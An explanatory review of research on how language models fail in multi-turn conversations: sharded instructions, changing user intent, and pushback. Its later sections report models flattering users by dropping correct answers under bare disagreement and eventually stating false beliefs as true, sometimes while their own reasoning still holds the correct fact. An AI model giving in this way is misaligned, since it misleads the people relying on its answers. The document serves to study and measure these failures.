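A seventh task, translation from German, showed no such loss. The user supplied two sentences at a time, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did about as well as when they got the whole document at once. Each new piece only adds to the translation, whereas learning that Andrew's pastries are miniatures changes the whole calculation. Laban and colleagues expect the problem mainly in tasks where the model must produce something fairly complex and each new detail can change all of it.

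### Does the model lose ability or reliability?

Laban and colleagues' best-known conclusion is that models lose little aptitude in conversation but a great deal of reliability. Both terms have exact definitions. Suppose a model attempts one instruction N times and gets scores S₁ to S_N:

Average performance P = (S₁ + S₂ + … + S_N) / N

Aptitude A = the 90th percentile of the scores

Unreliability U = the 90th percentile − the 10th percentile

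Aptitude is how well the model does in its good runs, and unreliability is the gap between its good and bad runs. The researchers calculated both for each instruction, then averaged the results. From FULL to SHARDED, aptitude fell by 16% on average while unreliability rose by 112%. In conversation, the gap between good and bad runs of the same instruction was about 50 points for nearly every model.

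These measures give odd results when answers are simply right or wrong. For example, a model might solve one instruction in nine of ten runs when it gets the full text, and in six of ten when it gets shards. Calculating the measures for these runs requires a rule for finding percentiles that fall between two scores. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (Handa and Azad, 2026) uses linear interpolation for the same two measures. For ten scores in order, this puts the 10th percentile nine-tenths of the way from the lowest to the second-lowest.

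With nine successes, the two lowest scores are 0 and 100, so the 10th percentile is 90. The 90th percentile is 100, which makes aptitude 100 and unreliability 10. With six successes, the two lowest scores are both 0, so aptitude is still 100 but unreliability rises to 100.

| Runs solved out of ten | P | A | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 9 | 90 | 100 | 10 |
| 6 | 60 | 100 | 100 |
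| 2 | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On right-or-wrong tasks, aptitude mostly measures whether the model succeeded at least twice in ten runs, so a model that solves the problem only twice still gets a perfect score.

Suppose a model's chance of solving each instruction falls from 0.9 to 0.6. Over many instructions with ten runs each, its average aptitude would stay at almost exactly 100, while its average unreliability would rise from about 30 to 96. The model would have become worse at every instruction, but an analyst would report that it had kept its aptitude and lost its reliability.

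Appendix E of the paper comes closest to a reply. It describes a hypothetical set of ten instructions on which average performance falls from 90 to 60. In one case, the model always solves six of them and never solves the other four, so its aptitude is 60 and its unreliability is 0. In another, it solves nine of them in six or seven runs out of ten, so both measures are 90. The same fall in the average can therefore appear as lower aptitude or higher unreliability, depending on how the failures are distributed. The experiment's results looked more like the second case.

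The appendix thus shows that the headline finding is not merely true by definition. The models mostly failed in some runs of an instruction and succeeded in others, rather than always failing on certain instructions, so starting a new conversation with the same information will often work. But the appendix does not answer the objection about a general decline, because its second example is such a decline and the measures count all of it as lost reliability. Since four of the six tasks are scored as right or wrong, average performance is the safer guide to how much the models lost.

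### Temperature and two-message conversations

Lowering the temperature makes a model's choice of words less random, but it did not make models reliable in sharded conversations, which suggests that this randomness is not the only cause of the trouble. Laban and colleagues tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 40 instructions, with 20 runs each. When the models received the full instruction, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8 and GPT-4o-mini's from 16.0 to 6.8. In sharded conversations, both models' unreliability was still about 30, even when the simulated user's temperature was also 0.

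Even at temperature 0, tiny rounding differences in the hardware sometimes change a token. This rarely matters in a single answer, but in a conversation, one different word in the first reply can lead the user to send a different second message, and the two conversations then diverge further.

Another experiment tested whether the shards were unrealistically small. The researchers took 31 instructions with eight shards each and merged the shards into seven, six and so on down to one. GPT-4o's unreliability was 19 with everything in one message, 49 with two shards and 71 with eight. GPT-4o-mini's was 32, 45 and 56. Most of the drop in aptitude also came with the second message, and GPT-4o-mini's aptitude fell from 90 to 68. Laban and colleagues acknowledge that instructions with eight shards are more complex than usual, so splitting a simpler task in two might do less harm.

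### How a conversation goes wrong

Llama-3.1-8B failed on a problem about the calories in Andrew's pastries. The first message gave no numbers, but the model assumed that there were four kinds of pastry, including a chocolate croissant and a hazelnut tiramisu strip, and made up a calorie count for each. When the user mentioned the cinnamon rolls and then the muffins, it added them as the fifth and sixth kinds. When the user explained that the pastries were miniatures, it recalculated the calories for the invented ones. By the last message it had worked out the correct totals of 40,000 calories for the rolls and 45,000 for the muffins, but it gave 45,000 as its answer instead of adding them together.

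Laban and colleagues looked for such patterns in all the conversations and proposed four causes.

The first is answering too early. In Code and Math, the model scored 30.9 on average in conversations where it first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the turns, against 64.4 where its first attempt came in the last fifth. Part of this difference may come from the method. A conversation ends as soon as an answer is correct, so a successful first attempt is always on the last turn. If the researchers measured timing against the turns that actually took place, this would raise the late group's scores.

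A second cause is that models tended to patch an earlier answer instead of starting again, which made their answers longer. Even correct programs were 27% longer in sharded conversations than when the model received the full instruction at once.

Models also made less use of information from the middle of the conversation. In the Summary task, where the user adds documents at each turn, 20% of the citations in eighth-turn summaries were to documents from the eighth turn, compared with 8% each for documents from the second and third turns.

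The last proposed cause is overly long replies. On five of the six tasks, all but Actions, conversations with the longest replies scored lower than those with the shortest, perhaps because longer replies contain more assumptions.

These are all correlations. A difficult instruction may lead to both long replies and wrong answers, and then shorter replies would not help. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose a different cause in the title of their paper, *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*. To find out whether the model's earlier replies contribute to its wrong answers, researchers have to change those replies and check whether the later answers change.

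### The authors' own limits

Laban and colleagues call their experiment a controlled stress test, not a direct measurement of conversations with real users. Their simulated user states the goal at the start, supplies every necessary detail by the end and never gives up. All the tasks are in English and have answers that a program or a judge model can score, so the results may not apply to creative writing, other languages or images.

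They believe the true problem is probably worse because real conversations are messier. That is plausible, but the experiment cannot show it, and real users might also do better. Someone asking about cinnamon rolls would probably object if the first reply described a chocolate croissant, but the simulated user went on to its next shard. The experiment also doesn't test what happens when users change their minds, because its shards never contradict one another.

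### Editing the model's earlier replies

*What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, published in September 2026, used the same 627 instructions to test newer models and to measure the effect of the models' own replies. The researchers ran everything at temperature 0 and graded only the final answer. On a scale from 0 to 1, sharding lowered the average score by 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.164 for Grok 4.5, 0.193 for GPT-4o, 0.211 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.224 for Qwen3-14B. GPT-5.6 Luna lost about 30% less than GPT-4o, so newer models may handle sharding better, but their scores still fall. Grok 4.5 had the highest score with full instructions but lost more than GPT-5.6 Luna.

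The researchers then took finished conversations and replaced each of the model's replies before the last one with the word "Acknowledged". They left the user's messages unchanged and had the model write its final answer again. If the model's earlier replies were the main cause of the drop, removing them should restore most of the score.

Without the models' earlier replies, the average score over 2,973 conversations rose by only 0.027, from 0.550 to 0.577, which is about a seventh of the average loss from sharding. Some tasks and models showed much larger effects, in both directions. Scores on Actions rose by 0.223, while scores on Code fell by 0.133, possibly because an early draft of a program is useful when writing the final one. DeepSeek V3.2's score fell by 0.149.

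In the right-or-wrong tasks, deleting the model's earlier replies fixed 303 of 595 failed conversations but caused 195 of 1,329 successful ones to fail. It is therefore a poor general remedy, because nobody knows during a conversation whether that conversation will fail.

Removing the replies also makes the history much shorter, which might have helped by itself. To check this, the researchers repeated the word "Acknowledged" until each replacement had as many words as the original reply. On a subset of 264 conversations, the gain was 0.068 with the long replacements and 0.069 with the short ones, so it came from removing the content of the replies rather than from shortening the history.

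#### Changing one reply at a time

In a second experiment, called Turn Surgery, the researchers replaced one of the model's earlier replies and had the model write all its later replies again, with the user's messages unchanged. They chose 237 conversations in which the model had scored lower than it did with the full instruction, and replaced each earlier reply one at a time. In 151 of them (63.7%), at least one of the replacements improved the final score. Among the 157 conversations with right-or-wrong answers, 48.4% had a replacement that turned a failure into a success.

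We can't conclude that a bad reply caused 63.7% of the failures, because the researchers tried about six edits per conversation, and each time the model wrote new replies that could be better by luck. If each attempt had a 15% chance of improving the score for reasons unrelated to the edit, six independent attempts would produce at least one improvement in 62% of conversations. The researchers also chose conversations that had gone badly, which left more room for improvement than for harm. When they reran 60 of the strongest edits twice, only 43 gave the same kind of result all three times.

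To control for this, the researchers took 40 of the Qwen3-14B conversations and had the model rewrite its later replies both with the edit and without it. The edits raised the score by an average of 0.085 over the unedited rerun. Of 219 edits, 57 helped, 127 made no difference and 35 did harm. Neutralising all the earlier replies at once raised the score for the same 40 conversations by 0.358 over an unedited rerun.

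These controls are the study's best evidence that a model's own words can cause it to fail, although they cover one fairly small model and mostly show what happens in conversations that had already gone badly. The harmful replies followed no simple pattern, and a reply's distance from the end of the conversation had almost no relation to the effect of changing that reply.

Because all these replays keep the user's messages fixed, the full effect of a bad reply could be larger or smaller than the measured one.

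### When the model can search for documents

Many chatbots use retrieval, in which a program searches a collection of documents and adds the most relevant passages to the prompt. Handa and Azad studied whether this prevents the drop. They sharded 750 questions that require several facts, such as when the *Real Housewives* series set in the largest city of a certain state began. They ran 1.5 million simulated conversations with ten models, using seven retrieval methods and no retrieval. They scored answers by word overlap with the correct answer and, like Laban and colleagues, counted the best attempt.

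Sharding lowered the score by an average of 11.7% when the search used all the user's messages so far, and by 16.3% when it used only the latest message. HippoRAG2, the retrieval method that did best with full questions, lost the most points.

With retrieval, rewording a question changes which documents the search finds even when the meaning is the same, a problem the original experiment could largely rule out. BM25, which looks for passages containing the same words as the query, lost 11.7 points from FULL to CONCAT. It gained back 5.2 points from CONCAT to SHARDED, since a new search at each turn gave it more chances to find the right passage. HippoRAG first extracts names and other key phrases from the question, so it lost only 1.4 points from rewording, but it lost another 3.4 when the question was spread over several turns.

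Averaged over the seven methods, rewording lowered scores by 5.8 points, and spreading the shards over several turns raised them by 0.6. The average loss with retrieval therefore comes from the new wording, so the 11.7% loss does not have the same cause as the 39% loss. Without the CONCAT condition, the whole loss would have appeared to come from the conversation.

Despite that average, the models used the documents less well when the question came in shards. Handa and Azad picked out about 55,000 pairs of runs in which the search found every necessary passage with both the full question and the shards. The models still scored 11.6 points lower in the sharded conversations, and they often failed to combine evidence that arrived over several turns.

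Restating the whole question at the end, as in RECAP, worked much better for some systems than in the original study. For the three retrieval methods that extract names or keywords first, it recovered 92% to 123% of the loss when the search used only the restatement. For the other four, it recovered 7% to 39%. Handa and Azad tested this with three models, so the main lesson for designers is that a restatement helps if it also makes a good search query.

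In their data, unreliability rose by 47% with retrieval while aptitude fell by only 1.9 points, as in the original study. Without retrieval, aptitude fell by 4.0 points and unreliability did not rise, so sharding does not always raise unreliability. However, the average score without retrieval started at only 23 out of 100, and when a model rarely succeeds, a further decline shows up as fewer good runs.

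### Training that narrows the gap

In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained models to do in a conversation what they could already do with a full instruction. In the first stage, the model learned from example conversations to wait or ask for missing details until it had enough information to answer. This made it too hesitant, so a second stage used the model as its own teacher. One copy read all the shards in a single message, while the other read them over several turns, along with its own replies. Training then moved the second copy's token probabilities for the final answer towards those of the first.

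They measured success by the recovery rate:

R = (score in conversation after training − score before) / (original single-message score − score before)

For five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, R was between 75% and 100% on the Math task. The trained models reached 92% to 100% of their original single-message scores and used up to 33% fewer tokens. A little extra training also closed most of the gap on Database and Actions.

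No stronger model supplied the final answers, so the models must already have had most of the ability they needed. This is better evidence that models keep their ability in conversation than a high aptitude score, which a model can get by succeeding in two runs out of ten.

Others have tried related methods. In *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) reward a model for correct answers and for holding back when it cannot answer. *MAIGO* (2026) also has a model teach itself, using a cleaned-up version of the conversation history. *TurnWise* reports that training on artificial conversations significantly narrows the gap for open models.

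*Found in Conversation* tested its models on the same kind of sharded conversation they were trained on. Waiting is always a good strategy there, because the simulated user eventually supplies every detail. A real user might stop after the second message or want a rough draft to react to, and a model that has learned to wait could then be less useful than it was before training.

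## When the user revises or changes the task

In the sharding experiments, the user's later messages add details but never contradict earlier ones. Real users also correct themselves and move on to other tasks. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) tested how models handle such changes, again using questions from existing benchmarks.

### Intent as a function with arguments

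Tack and colleagues describe what the user wants at turn t as:

Iₜ = (fₜ, Cₜ, Rₜ, yₜ)

Here fₜ is the function, meaning the task the user wants done, such as finding a restaurant. Cₜ is the set of arguments, which are the details of the task, such as the city and the cuisine. Rₜ contains the arguments that the user has revealed so far, and yₜ is the correct answer. The model sees only the messages and has to infer the rest. Intent can change in three ways:

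- Argument reveal: the user gives a detail for the first time. Someone who wants a restaurant in New York adds that they are vegan. R grows, while f and C stay the same.
- Argument revision: the user changes a detail they have already given, such as New York to Brooklyn. A value in C changes.
- Function switch: the user moves to a related task, such as booking a table, and some arguments carry over. f changes.

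### Building a conversation backwards

Changing a benchmark question usually changes its answer, so somebody would have to work out a new one. Tack and colleagues avoid this by starting from the end of the conversation. Suppose the original item asks a model to book a table at a vegan restaurant in Brooklyn. GPT 5.1 extracts the function (book a table) and the arguments (vegan, Brooklyn). It then invents an earlier value for one argument, New York, and an earlier task that leads naturally to booking, which is finding a restaurant. A scheduling program arranges the pieces so that each invented value comes before its correction:

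1. The user asks for a restaurant in New York.
2. The user adds that they are vegan.
3. The user changes the location to Brooklyn.
4. The user asks the model to book a table.

The last message mentions neither Brooklyn nor vegan food, but the user's combined requirements at that point match the original item, so the benchmark's answer is still correct. The original checker can score the final reply without a judge model. Earlier replies don't count towards the score.

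GPT 5.1 also checked the conversations, testing whether the extracted pieces contained everything needed for the answer, whether each invented value changed only one detail, and whether details from earlier tasks affected the final answer. The paper reports no human review, so GPT 5.1 might have misread an item and then approved its own mistake.

### Results for nine models

The researchers converted 450 benchmark items into conversations: 200 math problems from GSM8K, 100 database questions from BIRD-SQL, 100 research questions from BrowseComp+ and 50 items from SWE-Bench Verified. The model answers the BrowseComp+ questions by searching a document collection, and in SWE-Bench Verified it fixes real software issues. Each conversation had two reveals, two revisions and two switches, for a total of six transitions over seven turns. The table shows accuracy in percent, first with the original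 item in one message and then with the changing conversation.

| Model | GSM8K | BIRD-SQL | BrowseComp+ | SWE-Bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.1 | 98.0 → 82.0 | 72 → 66 | 49 → 34 | 72 → 0 |
| GPT 5.2 | 99.0 → 83.0 | 77 → 61 | 53 → 50 | 80 → 62 |
| GPT 5.5 | 99.0 → 80.5 | 80 → 71 | 65 → 57 | 86 → 80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.0 → 82.0 | 75 → 72 | 51 → 40 | 86 → 84 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.5 → 78.5 | 76 → 53 | 36 → 15 | 76 → 76 |
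| Grok 4.20 | 97.5 → 79.5 | 75 → 67 | 50 → 33 | 84 → 0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 97.0 → 75.5 | 72 → 66 | 44 → 30 | 82 → 70 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 96.5 → 79.5 | 75 → 68 | 55 → 52 | 86 → 72 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 95.5 → 73.5 | 61 → 56 | 17 → 5 | 56 → 0 |

Every model lost between 16 and 22 points on GSM8K. The losses on the other benchmarks varied much more.

The three zeros on SWE-Bench Verified are weak evidence of lost intent. Models work on these issues through tool calls, such as searching files or running tests, and most had a limit of 100 calls per turn. Tack and colleagues report that several models, including GPT 5.1, used up their calls or ran out of time. Fewer than 4 of the 100 calls per turn ran or edited code, and the rest were used to look around. A model that runs out of calls before it finishes the fix will fail even if it has correctly identified what the user wants.

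Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V3.2 also tended to reach the limit, so the researchers gave them 200 calls per turn, and they scored 72% and 76%. The paper doesn't report how the three models that scored zero would have done with 200 calls. GPT 5.1 solved 62% of the issues when the user only made revisions, but none when the user switched tasks. It scored 87% on GSM8K with the same number of switches, so it is unlikely to have misunderstood the user on all 50 software issues.

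### Which changes do the most harm

For GPT 5.5, the researchers also tested each type of change separately, with two changes of each type.

| Changes | GSM8K | BIRD-SQL | BrowseComp+ | SWE-Bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (one message) | 99.0 | 80 | 65 | 86 |
| Reveals | 96.0 | 76 | 46 | 80 |
| Revisions | 97.0 | 77 | 61 | 90 |
| Switches | 87.5 | 65 | 62 | 82 |
| Revisions and switches | 84.5 | 68 | 54 | 80 |
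| All three | 80.5 | 71 | 57 | 80 |

On GSM8K, two revisions lowered accuracy by only 2 points, while two switches lowered it by 11.5, so most of the headline drop comes from moving between tasks rather than from correcting details. Adding more changes of any type lowered GSM8K accuracy for all four models tested, and switches lowered it fastest. The pattern is less regular elsewhere. On BrowseComp+, reveals alone lowered scores by 19 points, but all three types together lowered them by only 8.

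The order of changes also affected results on GSM8K, where models did worse when more reveals or revisions followed a switch than when they had to answer right after it.

To test whether models track what the user wants, Tack and colleagues asked GPT 5.1 to state the user's current intent at the end of each turn, and a judge model compared each statement with the true intent. The statements were right 98% of the time with two reveals, 96% with two revisions and 82% with two switches. GPT 5.1 therefore misidentified the task more often when the user switched tasks, which could make it fail even if it had the skill to do the new one.

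### Reminders, training and harder tasks

The researchers tried two kinds of reminder with GPT 5.5 on BIRD-SQL, and both helped. One was an instruction to list the applicable conditions before answering. The other, oracle recap, restated the user's true current intent at every turn. With task switches, oracle recap raised accuracy from 65% to 75%, still below the 80% for a single message. Letting GPT 5.1 reason before answering made almost no difference.

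Training worked better for a small model. After fewer than 50 training steps on converted GSM8K problems, Qwen3-4B's score rose from 64% to 76% on conversations where the task changes, and from 94% to 95% on single-message problems.

Harder questions may make the problem worse. BIRD-SQL comes with optional hints that explain specialist knowledge. Without them, GPT 5.5's accuracy fell by a relative 3.6% with a single message and 9.0% in conversation. On 100 questions, that is about three and seven extra failures, so this is only weak evidence that difficulty and conversation compound each other.

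### What the samples and scripts can support

The samples are large enough to show that models do worse on GSM8K, where every model lost at least 32 of the 200 questions. But the samples are mostly too small to rank the models. For example, the GSM8K scores of GPT 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro differed by three questions.

On SWE-Bench Verified, GPT 5.5 fell from 86% to 80%, a difference of three issues, and Gemini fell from 86% to 84%, a difference of one. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against the usual error bars for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, but here we can simply count the changes. Even if GPT 5.5 failed three issues it had solved before and gained none, three changes would all go in the same direction by chance a quarter of the time. The results therefore don't show that Gemini handles changing requests better than GPT 5.5.

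The user's messages come from a script, so every model faces the same changes in the same order. Most are templates with openings such as "Wait, I need to correct that", although a language model reworded the BrowseComp+ messages to sound more natural. But the scripted user never notices a misunderstanding, and a model that asks which details still apply gets the next line of the script instead of an answer.

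The script probably also contains more changes than usual. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 real sessions between programmers and coding agents, and used language models to classify the users. They labelled the user a "mind changer", someone who redirects the goal partway through, in 4.6% of sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the code and 8.0% of other sessions. These figures are only a rough guide, because users without that label may still revise a detail and these programmers had chosen to publish their logs. The drop on GSM8K is best read as the effect of frequent changes, and it doesn't measure how often ordinary users run into the problem.

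### Failure to update, longer history or unclear wording

A lower score could mean that the model kept using outdated information, that the longer history distracted it, or that the user's messages were unclear.

Tack and colleagues tested how conversation length affected GPT 5.1's score on GSM8K. The model scored 87.0% with one change of each type over four turns. It scored 87.5% when repeated messages extended the conversation to seven turns, but 82.0% when the seven turns included two changes of each type. Extra turns alone did not lower the score, although repeating messages may also have helped by restating their contents.

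Unclear wording is harder to rule out. In one database conversation, the user says, "Hold on, instead of listing them, I want the count." The intended count covers only women born before 1950 in the Sokolov district, but the message doesn't say whether those conditions still apply. Oracle recap both clears up this ambiguity and helps the model remember, so its success cannot show whether the problem was unclear wording or forgetting. Giving the same conversations to people would help separate the two.

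#### Accepted and rejected changes

*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separated some of these effects using 414 of the sharded tasks. In one example, a user buying four bags proposes two instead partway through, then either confirms the change or decides to keep four. A neutral version inserts two clarifying messages in the same place. The averages below cover eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.

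| How the model receives the task | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One message | 91.7% |
| Several turns | 55.4% |
| Several turns, plus neutral clarification | 51.0% |
| Several turns, plus an accepted change | 49.9% |
| Several turns, plus a rejected change | 47.4% |

An accepted change lowered scores by only 1.1 points more than the same amount of neutral talk, while a rejected change lowered them by 3.6 points more, even though it left the task unchanged. Chen and colleagues also examined conversations that failed only after they inserted a change. The final answer contained the replaced requirement in 31% of the failures after an accepted change, and the rejected proposal in 60% of those after a rejection. Failure to update therefore seems to be only part of the explanation, though outdated information can also affect an answer without appearing in it.

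Putting the proposal and the decision in a single message also lowered accuracy, by 5.7 points for accepted changes and 7.5 for rejected ones. A fixed-task benchmark could detect some of this confusion if its prompts included changes of mind. Odd wording may have contributed to the drop. In one proposal, the user tells the model to use a new function name and then asks, "Would you recommend this option?"

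#### When the model is told the final request

*When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 125 tasks in which the user replaces some requirements and withdraws others. In the hardest conversations, the share of tasks each model fully solved was 34 to 45 percentage points lower than when it received the final request in one message. The 95% confidence interval for every model's drop began at 26 points or higher. People checked the invented changes, and an audit recovered the intended final request in 95% of cases, so unclear wording cannot explain most of the gap.

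Qwen3.5-122B scored an average of 0.778 with a single message, 0.734 in a conversation without revisions, and 0.469 in an equally long conversation with revisions. The difference between the last two scores reflects both changing the request and revealing it gradually, because the conversation without revisions states the whole request at the start. In a separate comparison, Zhang and colleagues gave the same model the exact final request just before it answered. Its score rose from 0.367 to 0.549, still far below the single-message score. Outdated material in the history can evidently hurt performance even when the model has been told what the user now wants.

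Simpler memory tests find a similar problem. *Unable to Forget* (2025) reports that models recall an item's latest value less accurately as the number of earlier values grows, and that input length does not explain the decline.

#### Newer agents and leftover traces

Results for newer web agents are more mixed. *DynaRev* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 30 website tasks, giving the requirements either all at the start or gradually during the work. Gradual delivery raised GPT-6.1 Sol's scores and lowered Claude Opus 5.5's. Across all the models, 32% of results improved and 28% got worse. This comparison covers only added requirements, so it doesn't measure how replacing a requirement affects scores. In another test, with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, rewriting the user's instructions as one updated request raised the score from 0.647 to 0.718, while restarting the browser lowered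 it to 0.586.

Checking only the final answer can also miss a model's failure to drop the old request. *AFVE-Bench* (Chu, 2026) had 11 models revise documents, such as a login guide, after the user replaced one approach with another. Of the 2,388 replies that human annotators judged to have fully adopted the new approach, 472 (20%) still showed traces of the old one, usually by contrasting the two. For example, a guide might open with "Unlike the earlier persistent-login approach", which would confuse a reader who had never seen the earlier draft.

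## When the user pushes back or the conversation runs long

A model can also fail when the task never changes. It may give the right answer and then drop it because the user disagrees, or agree a little more at each turn with an unfounded belief. In a long conversation, it may stop following its instructions or its safety training.

### What a score of 80 can hide

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. After every answer, right or wrong, the user says only that they disagree. The model abandons 24 of its right answers and corrects 10 of its wrong ones, so it ends with 66 correct answers (80 − 24 + 10).

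The first score did not show that the model would change at least 34 answers without being given an argument. The model switched away from 30% of its right answers, and the 14-point fall understates this loss because the model also corrected some wrong answers.

The final score also depends on which answers the user disputes. A user who objected only to the wrong answers would end with 90 right answers, and one who objected only to the right answers would end with 56.

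Let a be the model's first accuracy, c the share of wrong answers it corrects and d the share of right answers it drops. If the user disputes everything, accuracy changes by:

(1 − a)c − ad

The model breaks even when c/d equals a/(1 − a), which is 4 for a model that starts at 80% accuracy. In the example, c/d is only 1.7 (0.5/0.3). A more accurate model needs a higher ratio to break even because it has more right answers to lose. At 95% accuracy, the break-even ratio is 19.

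*When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (2026) applies this accounting to real models. When an expert disagreed with their answers, five models lost 1.9 to 16.1 points of accuracy, although all of them revised wrong answers more readily than right ones. Their break-even ratios were roughly 5 to 9, but GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash reached only 1.1 to 2.9, and the open models 4 to 6. A newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, was the only one to exceed its break-even ratio and the only one whose accuracy did not fall.

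### Pressure and good corrections

The 10 corrections in the example don't show that the model can recognise a good correction, because the user never offered one. To test that, researchers give models both right and wrong suggestions. Sinha, in *SycoBench-600*, calls the ability to accept the first and resist the second correction selectivity. *Wavering Oracles* (2026) calculates selectivity as the difference between two rates, here for four mostly older models:

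| Model | Adopts a right suggestion | Gives in to a wrong one | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.8% | 47.6% | 52.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 70.5% | 24.9% | 45.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 31.6% | 3.9% | 27.7 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 100% | 100% | 0 |

GPT-4o mini would rank first on a test with only wrong suggestions, although it ignored more than two-thirds of the correct ones. SmolLM3-3B, which accepts whatever the user proposes, would rank first if every suggestion were correct.

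### The turn at which a model yields

*Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) introduced SYCON-Bench, which follows a disagreement for five turns. It has 100 debates in which the model must defend an assigned position, 200 questions that take a stereotype for granted and 200 that contain a false assumption. The user's messages are written in advance. In the debates, the user repeats the same sentence of disagreement four times and never gives a reason. GPT-4o judges each reply.

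The benchmark has two measures. Turn of Flip is the average turn at which a reply first departs from the expected position. Number of Flip is how many times the model changes sides from one reply to the next. If a model holds its position for two turns, yields, recovers and yields again, it first flips on turn 3 and flips three times in total. Some published averages for Turn of Flip are below 1, so they evidently count the turns a model held its position before yielding, up to a maximum of five.

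Among the 17 models, size made a large difference in the debates. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct held out for 0.83 turns on average and changed sides 2.63 times, while the 72-billion-parameter version held out for 4.90 turns. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini held out for 4.97. By early 2025, the better models rarely gave in to disagreement alone. They had more trouble with false assumptions, where the best model, DeepSeek-R1, averaged 3.21 turns. Lack of knowledge explains only part of this, because when Hong and colleagues asked models directly whether the assumptions they had failed to challenge were true, the models correctly called 51% to 75% of them false.

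*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaces SYCON-Bench's script with a simulated user, played by Claude Sonnet 5, who believes something false and argues for up to 25 turns. The simulated user reads each reply before writing its next one-sentence objection. A judge model scores how firmly the tested model holds the correct position, from 4 down to 0. A score of 0, called a collapse, means the tested model states the false belief as a general truth in its own voice. In one run, DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that traffic lights detect cars by sensing metal. It still held firm at turn 9, but at turn 12 it agreed that the lights weigh the cars.

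The table shows the percentage of 100 conversations of each kind in which the model had collapsed by a given turn.

| Model | False assumption, turn 5 | Turn 10 | Turn 25 | Stereotype, turn 5 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 45 | 65 | 0 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42 | 62 | 74 | 9 | 21 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50 | 76 | 92 | 30 | 55 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51 | 93 | 97 | 41 | 62 |

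The columns for false assumptions include 2 to 8 conversations per model in which the model got the fact wrong from the start.

Tang and colleagues conclude that short tests underestimate sycophancy, and the table supports them. But the table doesn't show that models become more likely to yield as a conversation goes on. The collapse rate is cumulative and each conversation ends at the first collapse, so the rate can only rise. A model with a constant 5% chance of yielding at each turn would collapse in 23% of conversations by turn 5 and 72% by turn 25, not far from GPT-5.6 Terra's results. Because the test stops at the first collapse, it also can't show whether the model would have recovered.

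Tang and colleagues tested how much the simulated user's reactions matter by giving DeepSeek V4 Pro the scripted objections from SYCON-Bench. The model collapsed in 20% of conversations by turn 5, compared with 50% when the user was adaptive. When the user was adaptive but limited to SYCON-Bench's four lines of argument, the rate was 33%. So the script missed failures both because it could not respond to the model and because it had fewer arguments.

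Some models produce readable reasoning before they answer. When these models gave in to the user, their reasoning still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of cases, depending on the model and the type of question. Tang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model chooses to please the user. The finding shows that the model still had access to the fact, but it doesn't show why the model gave in.

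Claude Sonnet 5 was also the judge, so its own results are less reliable than the others. A human annotator agreed with its verdicts on 88 of 100 sampled turns.

### Holding firm without becoming cold

*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tests more ordinary situations than a 25-turn argument about traffic lights. A simulated user follows a plan but reacts to the model over five turns. In one example, a team lead suspects that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose. The model should keep answering that nobody has shown intent if the team lead merely insists that it take their side, but it should change its answer if the team lead produces a verified message in which the colleague admits it.

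A judge model reads the whole conversation and scores it separately for sycophancy and for whether the tested model acknowledged what the user had shared about their feelings and circumstances. A model can fail the second by being cold, even if everything it writes is true.

Pulipaka and colleagues also checked how measures that count every change of position score valid corrections. They ran 55 conversations in which the user brings valid new evidence. SYCON-Bench's method recorded a flip in 25 of them, but in 14 of those the model had rightly updated its view and done nothing else wrong. They then repeated an earlier test, SycEval, in which a single rebuttal follows each answer. With GPT-4o as the grader, 93 of 400 items counted as sycophantic, compared with 40 when Gemini 3.8 Flash graded the same answers. The researchers found that at least 20 of those 40 were valid corrections or grading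 errors.

The main experiment has 390 scenarios for sycophancy and 110 for coldness. The table gives failure rates for five of the eight models, first with an ordinary system prompt and then with one that told them to put accuracy first.

| Model | Sycophancy | Coldness |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 26.2 → 0.8 | 26.4 → 40.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 27.4 → 3.1 | 0.9 → 15.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 49.2 → 7.3 | 1.8 → 12.8 |
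| Kimi K3 | 59.7 → 22.3 | 4.5 → 9.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.4 → 7.4 | 5.5 → 41.8 |

A single instruction removed most of the sycophancy, but a test that measured only sycophancy would have missed the coldness that came with it. The trade-off depends on the prompt, however. A third prompt, which asked for both accuracy and proportionate warmth, brought GPT-6 Astra to 8.2% on sycophancy and 0% on coldness. Pulipaka and colleagues had tuned that prompt against their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere. They also report that with either of the first two prompts, no model failed by refusing to update on good evidence.

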